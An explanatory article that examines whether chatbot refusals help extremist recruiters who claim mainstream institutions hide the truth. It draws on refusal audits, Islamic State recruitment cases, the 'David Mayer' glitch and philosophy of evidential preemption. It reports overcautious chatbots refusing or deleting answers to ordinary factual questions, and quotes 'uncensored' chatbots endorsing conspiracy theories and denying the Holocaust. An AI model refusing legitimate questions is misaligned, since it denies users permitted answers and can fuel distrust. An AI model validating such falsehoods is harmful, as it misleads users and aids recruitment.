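# Chatbot refusals as confirmation of extremist claims that mainstream institutions hide the truth

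## The claim, its steps and the kinds of refusal

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT to decline some questions. One worry is that these refusals could help extremists recruit. A recruiter may tell a target that newspapers, teachers and technology companies will lie about a subject or avoid discussing it. If the target then asks a chatbot about the subject and it refuses to answer, the refusal can seem to confirm the recruiter's prediction, and the target may trust the recruiter more.

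In an invented example, a fifteen-year-old boy has been chatting for some weeks with a man from a gaming server. The man tells him that the companies will never let a chatbot say who controls the media, and that the boy can check this himself. The boy types "Who controls the media?" into a chatbot. It replies only "I can't help with that," and he sends the man a screenshot.

The boy's question is awkward for a chatbot because it sounds neutral but is also a common way into an old antisemitic conspiracy theory that Jews secretly run the press and broadcasting.

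### Four steps

The account breaks down as follows:

1. The recruiter gives an advance warning: a statement, made beforehand, that other sources will deny, censor or conceal what the recruiter says.
2. The target asks a chatbot.
3. The chatbot refuses.
4. The target reads the refusal as concealment and trusts the recruiter more.

Recruiters' messages, training manuals and court files can show whether recruiters give such warnings, but they seldom show whether the target then asked a chatbot. A researcher needs conversation logs, or interviews with people recruiters approached, to find that out.

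Whether the target gets a refusal also depends on which chatbot they use. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten systems for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organisation that studies extremism. They rated 162 of the 180 replies from Arya, the chatbot of the fringe platform Gab, as high risk. A target who asks Arya may well get agreement, leaving the recruiter no refusal to exploit.

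Evidence on refusals comes from audits, in which researchers send prepared questions to several chatbots and sort the replies. In one such audit, the Institute's study, Dukić and colleagues coded about 1,800 replies on antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. They simulated the users, so they could not measure whether refusals change anyone's trust in a recruiter. An earlier audit is more directly relevant to the invented case. According to National Herald's *Chatbots found to fuel conspiracy theories despite safety guardrails, study warns*, nearly all the chatbots tested firmly refused theories with racial or antisemitic elements, but their guardrails were weaker on some other theories. That audit tested older models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok-2 Mini.

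The change in trust needs an experiment. A researcher could have every participant hear the same claim from the same person, add an advance warning for a random half, and then show a random half of each group a refusal and the rest a full answer. If T is the average trust in the person who made the claim, the effect of the warning is:

[T(warned, refusal) − T(warned, answer)] − [T(unwarned, refusal) − T(unwarned, answer)]

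A positive value means that, compared with an answer, a refusal helps the speaker more after a warning than without one. The researcher would still have to measure trust in the speaker before the chatbot replies as well as after, because a full answer may lower trust by rebutting the claim. A refusal that changed nothing would then seem to have raised trust.

Annoyance with the chatbot is a different outcome and is easier to measure. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot replies for helpfulness, frustration and similar qualities. The study did not test whether a refusal made anyone trust a third person more.

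Evidence for one step does not show that the next one happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruiters warn half of their targets, half of those warned ask a chatbot, half of those who ask get a refusal, and half of those refused trust the recruiter more. The whole sequence then happens to one target in sixteen, although no single step is unusual.

### Why chatbots refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible next words. Developers then train the model further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. If the judges prefer a refusal whenever a question looks hateful or dangerous, the model will tend to refuse other questions that look similar, even if nobody has drawn up a list of forbidden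 facts.

Many services add a separate filter that checks the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as breaking the company's rules. The user then sees an error message or a prewritten sentence.

An outside researcher can only guess which of these mechanisms produced a given refusal. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, examined 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" a named political figure, in six languages, and found refusals in 3.3% of them. To guess the source of each refusal, they assumed that error messages and refusals repeated word for word came from filters, and that refusals in varied wording came from the model's own training. A model picks its words partly at random, so a refusal that comes from training may appear on one attempt and not the next, and the boy might have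 got an answer by asking again.

Some of the refusals had more ordinary causes. A few models replied that they did not know the person, which may have been true. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often than any other Western model in the study, most often for figures from the United States and other developed countries. That pattern fits a filter reacting to the names of prominent politicians better than it fits a company hiding a secret.

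Company policy is the third influence, and some of it is public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets rules for how the company's models should behave, including a red line against facilitating acts of violence. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an OpenAI post about an earlier version, endorsed users' freedom to explore and debate controversial topics "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI also said it intended that version to cover every reason for which it wants its models to refuse. On a plain reading of this policy, the boy's question should have got an answer.

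However, models can behave differently from what their developers' written policies say. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow these published rules, describes "significant gaps" between the rules and the models' behaviour. A refusal may therefore be a mistake by the company's own standards. But these gaps can also make a company's promises harder to trust. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. That promise is worth having, but a suspicious user can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it.

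### Wording, purpose and truth

Because training and filters both act on the text of a prompt, a refusal can depend on how a person words it. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models with neutral requests, such as one for classic jokes, and attached either a harmless purpose (a light-hearted coffee-table book) or a harmful one (jokes that someone could turn against a group). The models often complied when the purpose was harmless and refused in various ways when it was harmful, although the request itself was identical.

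Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, based on censored tweets and on prompts about topics that are sensitive in China, and made the wording as explicit as they could. They then extracted each prompt's topics and asked the models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. Complete refusals fell from 37.4% to 7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 32.5% to under 1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

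These figures need some care because the neutral version is not a paraphrase, and a model can answer "yes" to it without disclosing anything. The drop does show that the topic alone did not trigger most of the refusals. Neither experiment depended on whether a premise was true, and a model can refuse a loaded question whether its premise is true or false. The boy's screenshot shows how a system reacted to four words of text and is poor evidence of who owns newspapers.

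### Five kinds of reply

The term "refusal" covers replies that a reader would interpret quite differently. The table follows the classification by Zheng and colleagues, who call a blunt refusal "direct" and a full answer "full compliance". The example sentences are invented replies to the boy's question.

| Kind of reply | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | Declines, with no reason, information or alternative | "I can't help with that." |
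| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I won't answer that, because the question often leads to claims that demean a religious group." |
| Redirection | Declines, but offers something related | "I can't go into that, but I can show you how to look up who owns a newspaper." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general, safe information and withholds the harmful detail, without announcing a refusal | "Media ownership varies from country to country and involves several kinds of owner." |
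| Full answer | Answers the question completely | "Companies, wealthy families, states and public bodies own most of the media, and the idea that Jews secretly control them is an antisemitic conspiracy theory." |

Partial compliance suits a question about explosives, where there is a dangerous detail to leave out, better than the boy's question, where it is hard to say what that detail would be and the reply just becomes vague. Users in the study by Zheng and colleagues disliked partial compliance less than other ways of withholding an answer, but the researchers also write of an "illusion of compliance". A target already looking for evasion might notice the vagueness and count it as evasion.

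The reason in an explained refusal matters as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason that the models gave:

- ethics, such as the harm or illegality of the act: 70%;
- no reason at all: 23%;
- the company's policy or the model's own rules: 6%;
- a lack of ability: 1%.

When a chatbot refuses on grounds of policy, it says something like "my guidelines do not allow me to discuss this". The man on the gaming server had predicted almost exactly that. An explained refusal could be more useful to him than a blunt one, if the explanation is that somebody has forbidden the answer. This is a conjecture about readers, because Li and colleagues studied only the models' replies.

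Refusals without a reason came mostly from older models. Such refusals made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals and the majority for two Llama 3.1 models. Not all of them were blunt in the table's sense, since a reply can omit the reason and still offer to help with something else. In a further 2% of requests, a filter blocked the exchange and the model returned no message.

Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because they define refusal differently. Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a form of refusal, while Li and colleagues treat it as a separate category for replies that deliver a recognisable part of what the user wanted.

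### Refusal and censorship

The recruiter warns that the chatbot will decline to answer, and claims this is because someone wants to hide the truth. Yadav and colleagues define a refusal as any case in which a model declines to answer, whether for reasons of ethics, safety or ignorance. They define censorship as the subset of refusals that serve to suppress politically sensitive content, often under outside norms, regulations or pressure. They call the line between the two "inherently challenging" to draw, and they draw it in two ways themselves. They treat a drop in refusals after the political content is removed as a sign of censorship in one passage, but count the refusals that remain as censorship in another.

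Noels and colleagues use "censorship" more loosely. They call an explicit refusal on a political topic "hard censorship" and an answer that silently leaves out something important "soft censorship". They do not require intent, because outsiders often cannot establish it. By this definition the boy did encounter censorship, even if a clumsy filter caused the refusal. To call it censorship in the narrower sense, he would have to know why the chatbot refused, and he cannot learn that from the one-line reply.

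Some chatbot refusals do result from political censorship. Chinese regulation requires generative AI systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Noels and colleagues found that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese political figures than about others, and that DeepSeek declined to describe the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Models can also censor topics without the developer having decided that they should. The same paper cites research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when they wrote in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because the models learned from censored text.

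### Ideological questions and operational requests

An ideological question, such as "Who controls the media?", is about what is true or fair, or who or what is to blame. An operational request is for practical help with violence, recruitment, harassment or propaganda, such as a plan for an attack or a message to draw classmates into a group.

Few people object when a chatbot refuses an operational request, even bluntly. When OpenAI introduced its first Model Spec in 2024, it gave "I can't help with that." as the ideal reply to someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. The boy in the invented case got the same reply when he asked a question about the world. The dispute is about refusals to answer questions like his.

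Developers draw a similar line. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It aims to allow neutral questions about violence asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, without giving operational detail. OpenAI concedes the line can be subtle. A request for the most persuasive possible essay on who controls the media has an ideological subject, but the essay would be propaganda, so the request belongs with the operational ones.

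Li and colleagues used only requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, so their percentages describe how models word refusals of such requests. They don't measure how often a chatbot would refuse the boy.

Answering also carries the risk of uncritical validation, where a reply accepts the user's framing without challenging its errors or harmful assumptions. Among the higher-risk replies that Dukić and colleagues collected, the most common harm was validating a conspiracy theory, which occurred far more often than direct incitement to violence. If the boy's chatbot had agreed with the man, that agreement would itself have helped to recruit the boy.

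## What recruiters say about mainstream sources, and cases where a refusal was taken as proof

### Islamic State recruiters

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, did much of its recruiting of Westerners on Twitter, where outsiders could watch. The extremism researcher J. M. Berger (2015), in *Tailored Online Interventions*, monitored about 1,600 accounts. They belonged to English-language supporters and recruiters and to the people those users followed or talked to. He describes recruitment as a rough sequence:

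1. A recruiter finds a target, or a curious person finds a recruiter. The recruiter often just answers questions in a friendly way.
2. Several supporters form a small community around the target and are available at all hours. They begin to encourage the target to cut off other people.
3. The conversation moves to private messages, often encrypted.
4. The recruiters encourage action, such as online activism, travel to Islamic State territory or an attack.

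Warnings about other sources appear in the second stage, once the target has got to know the recruiters. Supporters told targets that non-Muslims could not be trusted, and that Muslims with mainstream beliefs were misguided or had even abandoned the faith. Some discouraged targets from attending mosques, and one asked in a tweet whether the Prophet would have held police recruitment days in his mosque.

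These tweets attack a source without predicting what it will say. Hearing that an imam works with the police gives a target a reason not to listen to him. A refusal can make a warning come true only if the warning predicted it, for example by saying that the imam will refuse to discuss the caliphate. The target can then test that prediction. Most of Berger's public examples make no such prediction. Recruiters may have made more specific predictions in private messages, which he could not see.

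The warnings did not always work. One supporter publicly criticized a conservative Muslim for lacking loyalty to other Muslims, but the man seems to have ignored the criticism.

The record is fuller for one target, a 23-year-old Sunday school teacher in rural Washington state whom The New York Times called Alex. Its report, which also ran in Gulf News as *How a young American fell in love with Daesh* (Daesh is another name for Islamic State), draws on interviews and on emails, tweets, private messages and Skype chats that Alex and her family shared.

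Alex went on Twitter in August 2014, after Islamic State beheaded the journalist James Foley, to understand why anyone would support this. Supporters answered her politely. By the end of the year a man called Faisal was talking to her for hours a day, and in late December she converted to Islam. When she found a mosque near her home, Faisal looked it up and saw that its steering committee had published a statement disavowing Islamic State. He told her to stay away, saying that the government had infiltrated the mosque and that it would teach her the "wrong kind of Islam", according to The World (2015), which interviewed the reporter.

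The statement might have made a new convert want to hear the mosque's side, but Faisal used it as a reason to stay away from the mosque. The newspaper bases his remark on Alex's account and could not reach Faisal for comment. Because she stayed away, nobody at the mosque had a chance to answer her or to refuse. In the account about chatbots, the recruiter instead relies on the target asking the chatbot.

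About two months after her first contact with Islamic State supporters, Alex asked her Presbyterian pastor whether the Trinity made Christians polytheists. She said he was friendly at first but ushered her out after 15 minutes, telling her to trust in the mystery of God. At the next service she did not stand for communion. She discussed this with another supporter, Monzer Hamad, and two days later wrote to him that she could agree that Jesus was a prophet and not God.

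This is the closest her story comes to a refusal that helped a recruiter, but it is weak evidence for the account. Before she saw the pastor, Hamad had already unsettled her by using Bible verses to argue that Christ was a prophet and not God. The article does not report that Hamad warned her the pastor would evade the question. Her beliefs might have changed in the same way even if the pastor had patiently discussed theology with her for an hour.

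A full answer from a mainstream source did not settle things either. She later searched for Faisal's name on Google and found reports of several arrests and a prison sentence for possessing firearms. When she asked him about this, apologising for prying, he said that the authorities had harassed him because he was a Muslim. This fitted his earlier claim that the United States persecuted Muslims.

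Much of the recruiters' hold on Alex had little to do with information. She was lonely, and they sent her books, chocolate and money. When strangers on Twitter told her in February 2015 that the supporters were grooming her, she replied that cutting ties was hard and "they gave me stuff". Mubin Shaikh, a former extremist recruiter who tried to help her, told the newspaper that recruiters look for isolated people and isolate those who aren't already. A recruiting manual by al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that became Islamic State, contains similar advice. In the passages the newspaper quotes, the recruiter is to spend time with the target, listen closely and begin with religious rituals.

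A case from Brussels follows the order Berger describes. According to Truthdig's *How One Teenage Girl Was Almost Lured Into Joining Islamic State*, a girl called Maysa posted a selfie in Islamic dress, and a young woman contacted her and introduced her to a group of friends. They talked first about Islam and the failings of "so-called Muslims", then about the persecution of Muslims worldwide, and finally about Islamic State. By then Maysa had heard reasons to discount the Muslims most likely to object.

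Distrust of the press can develop without a recruiter. According to The Aquila Report, a Mississippi student who tried to join the group in 2015 believed that American media coverage of it was a "thick cloud of falsehood." She had watched propaganda videos online, and the people she took for recruiters were undercover FBI employees.

### Claims of censorship on the far right

On the far right and among conspiracy broadcasters, the nearest equivalent is the claim that journalists and technology companies suppress the truth. Greece Fact Check describes how Mike Adams, who runs the conspiracy site NaturalNews.com, used this claim to build his audience. He first set up a network of linked websites with its own search engine. From about 2016 he urged followers to leave "censored" platforms such as Google and Facebook for services he ran, and in 2024 he released his own chatbot, Neo-LLM. The far-right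 broadcaster Stew Peters's network followed a similar pattern, according to the same article.

This evidence is less direct than Alex's messages. It shows what broadcasters told their existing followers, but not a recruiter giving the warning to a particular person at a known stage of their contact, or how that person responded.

General complaints about bias are a separate case, and many come from people with no link to extremism. In *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias*, the president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group, told Fox News that chatbots "cannot be trusted". The article also faulted three chatbots for saying little about a Senate candidate's old Reddit posts. Nobody in it predicts a refusal or asks readers to trust an extremist instead. But someone who has heard such complaints for years might read a refusal as concealment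 even without a recruiter's warning, which would make the effect of such warnings harder to measure.

### Stigmatised knowledge

The political scientist Michael Barkun uses the concept of "stigmatized knowledge" to explain why rejection by mainstream institutions may fail to discredit a claim. *Conspiracy theories as stigmatized knowledge* (Barkun, 2015) applies the term to claims that have been "ignored or rejected" by the institutions people rely on to check them. He lists universities, scientists and doctors, government agencies, the major news media and sometimes religious authorities. Most conspiracy theories fit this category, as do beliefs about Atlantis and unaccepted cancer cures.

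Barkun argues that believers tend to see mainstream institutions as one network whose members protect each other. If a newspaper, a university and a health agency all reject a claim, someone who holds this view counts one objection where most people would count three, and may take the agreement as a sign of a cover-up. Barkun writes that for such people, rejection by authorities is a sign that a belief must be true.

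He wrote before modern chatbots existed, and they are not on his list, but a believer could easily add a product made by a large technology company.

Believers also value what looks like evidence. Catholic World Report quotes Barkun's remark that stigmatised knowledge appeals to them because of its "allegedly empirical basis". A chatbot's refusal fits this preference because anyone can ask the question and screenshot the result.

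Barkun's idea applies to rebuttals as much as to refusals. If the boy in the invented example already thought this way, a full answer that called the theory antisemitic and false would also count as rejection, and he might take it as further proof. Barkun also thinks that the White House made a fringe rumour more respectable when it released birth documents to answer the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad.

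Barkun's article is an interpretation of conspiracy subcultures and includes no survey or experiment. It also describes people who already believe conspiracy theories. A boy who asks a chatbot who controls the media presumably still thinks it might tell him something, so he may not reason like those believers yet.

### Refusals that people read as concealment

Islamic State's recruiters talked to Alex and Maysa years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so those two cases cannot show whether recruiters now predict chatbot refusals. Later refusals involving "David Mayer", Andrew Doyle and Peter Isackson did raise suspicion among internet users and commentators, but there is no sign that a recruiter had predicted them. These later cases are evidence of how people interpret a refusal, but not of whether it makes them trust an extremist.

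#### "David Mayer"

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the chatbot displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, the error appeared even when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards.

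The error message gave no reason, so users came up with their own explanations. 404 Media counted five threads about it on the Reddit forum r/conspiracy, where many posters guessed that the name belonged to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir of the banking family that features in many antisemitic conspiracy theories. No recruiter is known to have led them from the software error to this old story about Jewish power.

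ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would write about "David de Rothschild" and failed only when it began to produce the exact words "David Mayer". This weakens the theory, because a company trying to hide the man would be unlikely to leave his better-known name unblocked. De Rothschild told The Guardian that he had not asked anyone to remove his name and had never had any contact with ChatGPT.

OpenAI then said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Mind Matters, drawing on other reporting, adds that this was an internal privacy tool. It notes that ChatGPT also had trouble with the names of other people who might conceivably have asked for limits on information about themselves, such as the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. This fits a privacy filter much better than a plot to protect a banking family.

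The explanation was still incomplete. ZME Science called the problem "a glitch of unspecified nature", and users could not inspect the tool themselves. It is also unclear how many people the theory convinced. Five threads on a conspiracy forum show that some people there discussed it, and many of them may already have distrusted technology companies.

#### An answer that disappeared

A deleted answer may look more suspicious than a blunt refusal, because the user has seen that there was something to delete. In *Will AI become the ultimate censor?*, the British writer Andrew Doyle describes asking ChatGPT about a man convicted of a sexual offence against a 13-year-old girl. His question stated that the court had reduced the man's sentence "on the grounds of cultural differences". ChatGPT began to summarise the case, then removed the text and reported a violation of its content policies. Doyle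 published a video of this.

He points out that newspapers had covered the case, and asks whether ChatGPT considers it unacceptable for the public to know about it. A more ordinary explanation is that a separate filter deleted the answer. The model had started to answer, so its training had evidently not stopped it, and a filter that blocks sexual content about children could easily react to an accurate summary of this crime. A researcher could compare the two explanations by asking about similar offences by men of different backgrounds. If the filter deleted those answers too, the offender's religion or origin would not be the reason.

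Doyle got a full answer to the same question from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the passage he quotes, the judge had cited the man's immaturity and naivety and the influence of his religious education. ChatGPT's filter removed a summary that might have included the same details, and a reader who saw only the deletion would be left with the simpler story in Doyle's question.

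#### A refusal in one language

Isackson (2026) reports in *Whose Safety?* that Google's Gemini refused to answer his question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a match, but answered a similar question in English. Gemini's reply attributed the refusal to its safety filters. Isackson sees the episode as a reason to ask how corporate interests limit what people can learn from AI.

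Differences in a chatbot's responses between languages can have innocent or political causes. A filter may just work worse in French, for example. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, refused questions in English when Euronews tested it, and in Ukrainian it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers. Political control is a more plausible explanation there, but a user who sees a single refusal can't tell whether the cause is innocent or political.

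#### How often such refusals happen now

Chatbots now seem less likely to refuse news questions than they were at the time of the "David Mayer" error. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with prompts about false claims in the news. In 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), but in NewsGuard's 2025 test they answered every prompt. The share of replies containing false information rose from 18% to 35% over the same period. A recruiter who told a target that chatbots would refuse such questions in 2025 would probably have been wrong, though the chatbot might have given the target a false answer.

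### Chatbots sold as uncensored

Some companies use the refusals of mainstream chatbots to advertise their own chatbots. Uncensored AI, founded in Omaha, Nebraska, in 2023, promises to "provide unfiltered information and tackle controversial topics head-on". Its name implies that other chatbots are censored.

NewsGuard examined the product in 2026, and the Euronews journalists Thomas and Schumann reported its findings in *Uncensored AI*, along with tests of their own. NewsGuard found the chatbot had claimed that the 2020 American presidential election was rigged, that Israeli agents killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and that Donald Trump staged attempts on his own life. Influencers including Sulaiman Ahmed, Mike Engleman and Matt Wallace, who together had 3.4 million followers on X, shared screenshots of such replies to make the theories look credible.

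Ahmed, for example, asked the chatbot who it thought had killed Kirk, and it replied that Israeli intelligence "or their proxies" were probably responsible. There is no evidence for this. Prosecutors have charged a Utah man, Tyler Robinson, and a judge ruled in September 2026 that they had enough evidence for a trial, as PolitiFact reported. Robinson has pleaded not guilty.

These influencers used chatbot screenshots as evidence, as the man on the gaming server might, but their screenshots showed a chatbot agreeing with them. A recruiter could show a target a refusal from ChatGPT next to a confident answer from Uncensored AI, and present the first as fear and the second as honesty. The reporting on Uncensored AI does not describe anyone doing this. It also does not show how many of the accounts' 3.4 million followers saw or believed the posts, and that total probably counts some people more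 than once.

In the Euronews tests, the chatbot described the "Great Replacement", a far-right theory that elites are deliberately replacing Europe's population with migrants, as a "documented policy". It also denied the Holocaust. When asked whether the European Union manipulates national elections, it said yes, and added that the public did not know because "most journalists are either bribed or brainwashed". Anyone who believes that reply has a reason to dismiss newspapers that contradict it, and no recruiter had to supply that reason. When the journalists repeated a question, however, they sometimes got a more nuanced answer.

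Gab's Arya appeals to a similar audience. Gab, a social network, has long promoted itself as a free-speech alternative to the large platforms, a pitch that depends on the belief that other companies silence their users. Adams's Neo-LLM is a similar product, and Vice's *AI Chatbots Are Being Programmed to Spread Conspiracy Theories* cites reporting by the Australian outlet Crikey that other conspiracy theorists are developing their own.

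Such a product offers an immediate answer to someone a mainstream chatbot has just refused. It also offers a flattering explanation of the refusal, that the question was a good one and the other company was afraid of it. A chatbot built to answer everything will also answer questions with false premises, so the fact that it replies is not evidence that the reply is true, even though the contrast with the refusal can seem to confirm the flattering explanation. The danger to the boy in the example is considerable, since Dukić and colleagues rated nine in ten of Arya's replies as high risk.

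A company's marketing shows which customers it hopes to attract, but not how many people move to its chatbot after a refusal elsewhere. Measuring this would require browsing records or interviews that follow the same people from one service to the next, including those who reword the question, try another mainstream chatbot or give up. Even if many people switched to Arya, it would be unclear whether the refusal led them there or whether they were already using Arya and had gone to ChatGPT expecting to be refused.

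## When a predicted refusal counts as evidence

The people who suspected a plot behind the "David Mayer" error were probably wrong, but they may have reasoned well. How strongly a refusal suggests concealment depends on what a person expected beforehand, and a recruiter's advance warning changes those expectations. Philosophers have studied such warnings, mostly in cases where outsiders disagree with a claim rather than refuse to discuss it.

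### Warnings that others will disagree

In 2015 the American commentator Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited. O'Reilly said the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. *Evidential Preemption*, by the philosopher Endre Begby (2021), is named after this tactic of telling people in advance that others will disagree, so that the disagreement loses its force when it comes. Begby argues that whenever it is rational to accept a speaker's claim, it is also rational to accept the speaker's warning about what others will say.

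Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, quotes the reasoning at length before rejecting it. For the boy in the invented example, it would run like this:

1. The boy has good reason to trust the man's claim about who controls the media.
2. The man can be reliable about this only if he has weighed the evidence on both sides, so the boy also has reason to trust his judgement of that evidence.
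3. By giving the warning, the man lets the boy know that he has already considered what others will say and found it unconvincing.
4. When the boy later hears the others, he learns nothing that the man had not allowed for, and he can go on believing the claim.

Begby also argues from probability that evidence a person fully expects should change their mind less than evidence that surprises them, and that the warning leads them to expect the disagreement. In a passage that Butzer quotes, Begby says the tactic works best on contested subjects, where it is easy to supply a "plausible back story" about why others would be wrong or would want to mislead. The man on the gaming server supplies such a story when he says the companies will never let a chatbot tell the truth.

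Butzer's main objection is that the warning should already make a listener more doubtful. Suppose someone asks a stranger for the time, and she replies that it is two o'clock but that other people may say four. A plain "two o'clock" would have been convincing, but the warning gives the listener a reason to doubt her, so he should immediately believe her less. If another passer-by does say four, this changes little because he has already allowed for it. Butzer concludes that the warning only brings the loss of confidence forward.

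He also argues that a warning gets all its force from trust the listener already had. He imagines asking a random passer-by about the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. If she warns that others will defend the decision, her warning deserves no weight. The same warning from a professor of constitutional law might justify ignoring a television pundit later, but the professor's expertise would have justified that without the warning.

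Begby replies with the case of a listener who has good reason to trust one speaker, Smith, and knows nothing about another, Jones. If Jones disagreed without warning, the listener might have to become less confident in Smith's claim. Begby thinks Smith can prevent this by announcing in advance that Jones is unreliable. Butzer answers that the listener learns of Jones's disagreement when Smith mentions it, and should take it into account then, even if the effect is small.

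Butzer seems to have the stronger argument about an ideal listener. He accepts that the tactic often persuades real listeners, usually because they already trust the speaker. That fits Berger's observation that Islamic State supporters let a target get to know them before attacking other sources. If the boy made a mistake, it was probably during the weeks of friendly chat, when he started to treat a stranger as an authority on the media.

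Preemption does not fully explain the chatbot case, however. A warning might neutralise a newspaper's denial of the man's theory, which is testimony against it, but a chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" gives the boy no testimony to neutralise. Neutralising evidence would also leave his belief unchanged, whereas the worry is that refusals increase his belief or trust.

### Echo chambers

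In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates two situations that people often confuse. Someone in an epistemic bubble has not come across other views, perhaps because all their friends read the same things, and hearing those views can solve the problem. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for distrusting outsiders. Hearing other views may not help its members, because they already have reasons to dismiss those views.

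Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will deny this and call the members lunatics. When outsiders do, the members hear what they expected, which is Begby's effect. Nguyen adds a second effect. Because the leader's prediction came true, the members have "some reason" to trust the leader more, and they will give more weight to the next prediction.

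Nguyen also gives a real case, an online forum where believers discussed Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child sex trafficking ring run from a pizza restaurant in Washington. One member, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. The forum decided that Welch was a paid actor and took his report as more proof of the plot. This shows how a group can absorb contrary evidence. But Nguyen does not report that anyone had predicted Welch's findings, so the case is weaker evidence for the effect of a fulfilled prediction.

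People who reason this way need not be lazy or stupid. Nguyen imagines a teenager raised in an echo chamber who looks for new sources, checks experts' credentials and trusts their own theories more when the predictions come true, all of which would be good habits elsewhere. He also points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. Whether a group is mistaken therefore depends on whether outsiders deserve its distrust, not just on whom it trusts.

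A stronger objection to rewarding the leader for a correct prediction is that a prediction's success means little unless it could have failed. People will deny that Martian ghosts control them whether or not it is true, so predicting the denial correctly shows almost nothing about what the leader knows. Butzer makes a similar point about the passer-by who predicts disagreement over the Supreme Court, arguing that it would be absurd to believe her more because somebody then disagreed.

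### Self-sealing theories

In *Conspiracy Theories*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) find a similar resistance in the theories themselves. They define a conspiracy theory as one that explains an event by the schemes of powerful people who try to conceal their role. They call such theories self-sealing because believers can treat evidence against the theory as the conspirators' work. When the magazine *Popular Mechanics* rebutted theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, some believers replied that one of its reporters was a cousin of the Homeland Security Secretary and was spreading disinformation. Others accepted that a plane, not a missile, had hit the Pentagon, but decided that the government had invented the missile theory to make other theories look foolish.

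If a government ignores a theory, the public may conclude that the theory is too silly to answer, but its promoters will say that the government has no answer. If the government rebuts the theory, people may infer that officials consider it plausible, or that many others already believe it. Sunstein and Vermeule say that governments typically stay silent until a theory becomes popular. They recommend rebutting more theories, because rebutting many singles each one out less.

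A chatbot, unlike a government, cannot wait to see whether the theory spreads, because the user has already raised the subject. It also answers questions about almost everything else, so one more answer does little to make a theory look important, and a refusal stands out more. On this point their reasoning favours answering, although they were writing about governments and had no data on chatbots.

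The philosopher David Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that many conspiracy theories are true or justified, and that exposing real conspiracies benefits the public. Sunstein and Vermeule accept that some are true, citing the Watergate bugging and the CIA's LSD experiments, and they limit their proposals to theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. The objection still matters here because real conspirators also hide evidence and issue denials, so the boy can't tell whether a theory is false from the fact that it predicts a cover-up.

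The boy can count the extra assumptions. Any theory can survive contrary evidence if its supporters add enough assumptions, but each one makes the theory less likely. A secret that requires the help of rival newspapers, several governments and every large technology company should be harder for him to believe than a secret kept by one firm. Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that someone who distrusts that many institutions has lost the grounds for many other beliefs.

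### How much a refusal should change a belief

A short calculation makes these arguments more exact. Let H be the claim "the truth is being hidden" and R the event that the chatbot refuses. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the probability of H, and of its opposite, once the user has seen the refusal:

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

P(not H | R) = P(R | not H) × P(not H) / P(R)

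Dividing the first line by the second removes P(R):

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

After a refusal, the odds that the truth is being hidden (the posterior odds) equal the odds before the refusal (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the refusal if the truth is being hidden, divided by its probability if it is not.

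The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% probability that institutions are hiding the truth, which is odds of 1 to 9. After the recruiter's warning, the user expects a refusal with probability 0.95 if the truth is being hidden and 0.20 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. When the chatbot refuses, the odds become 4.75 to 9, and the user's belief rises from 10% to about 35%.

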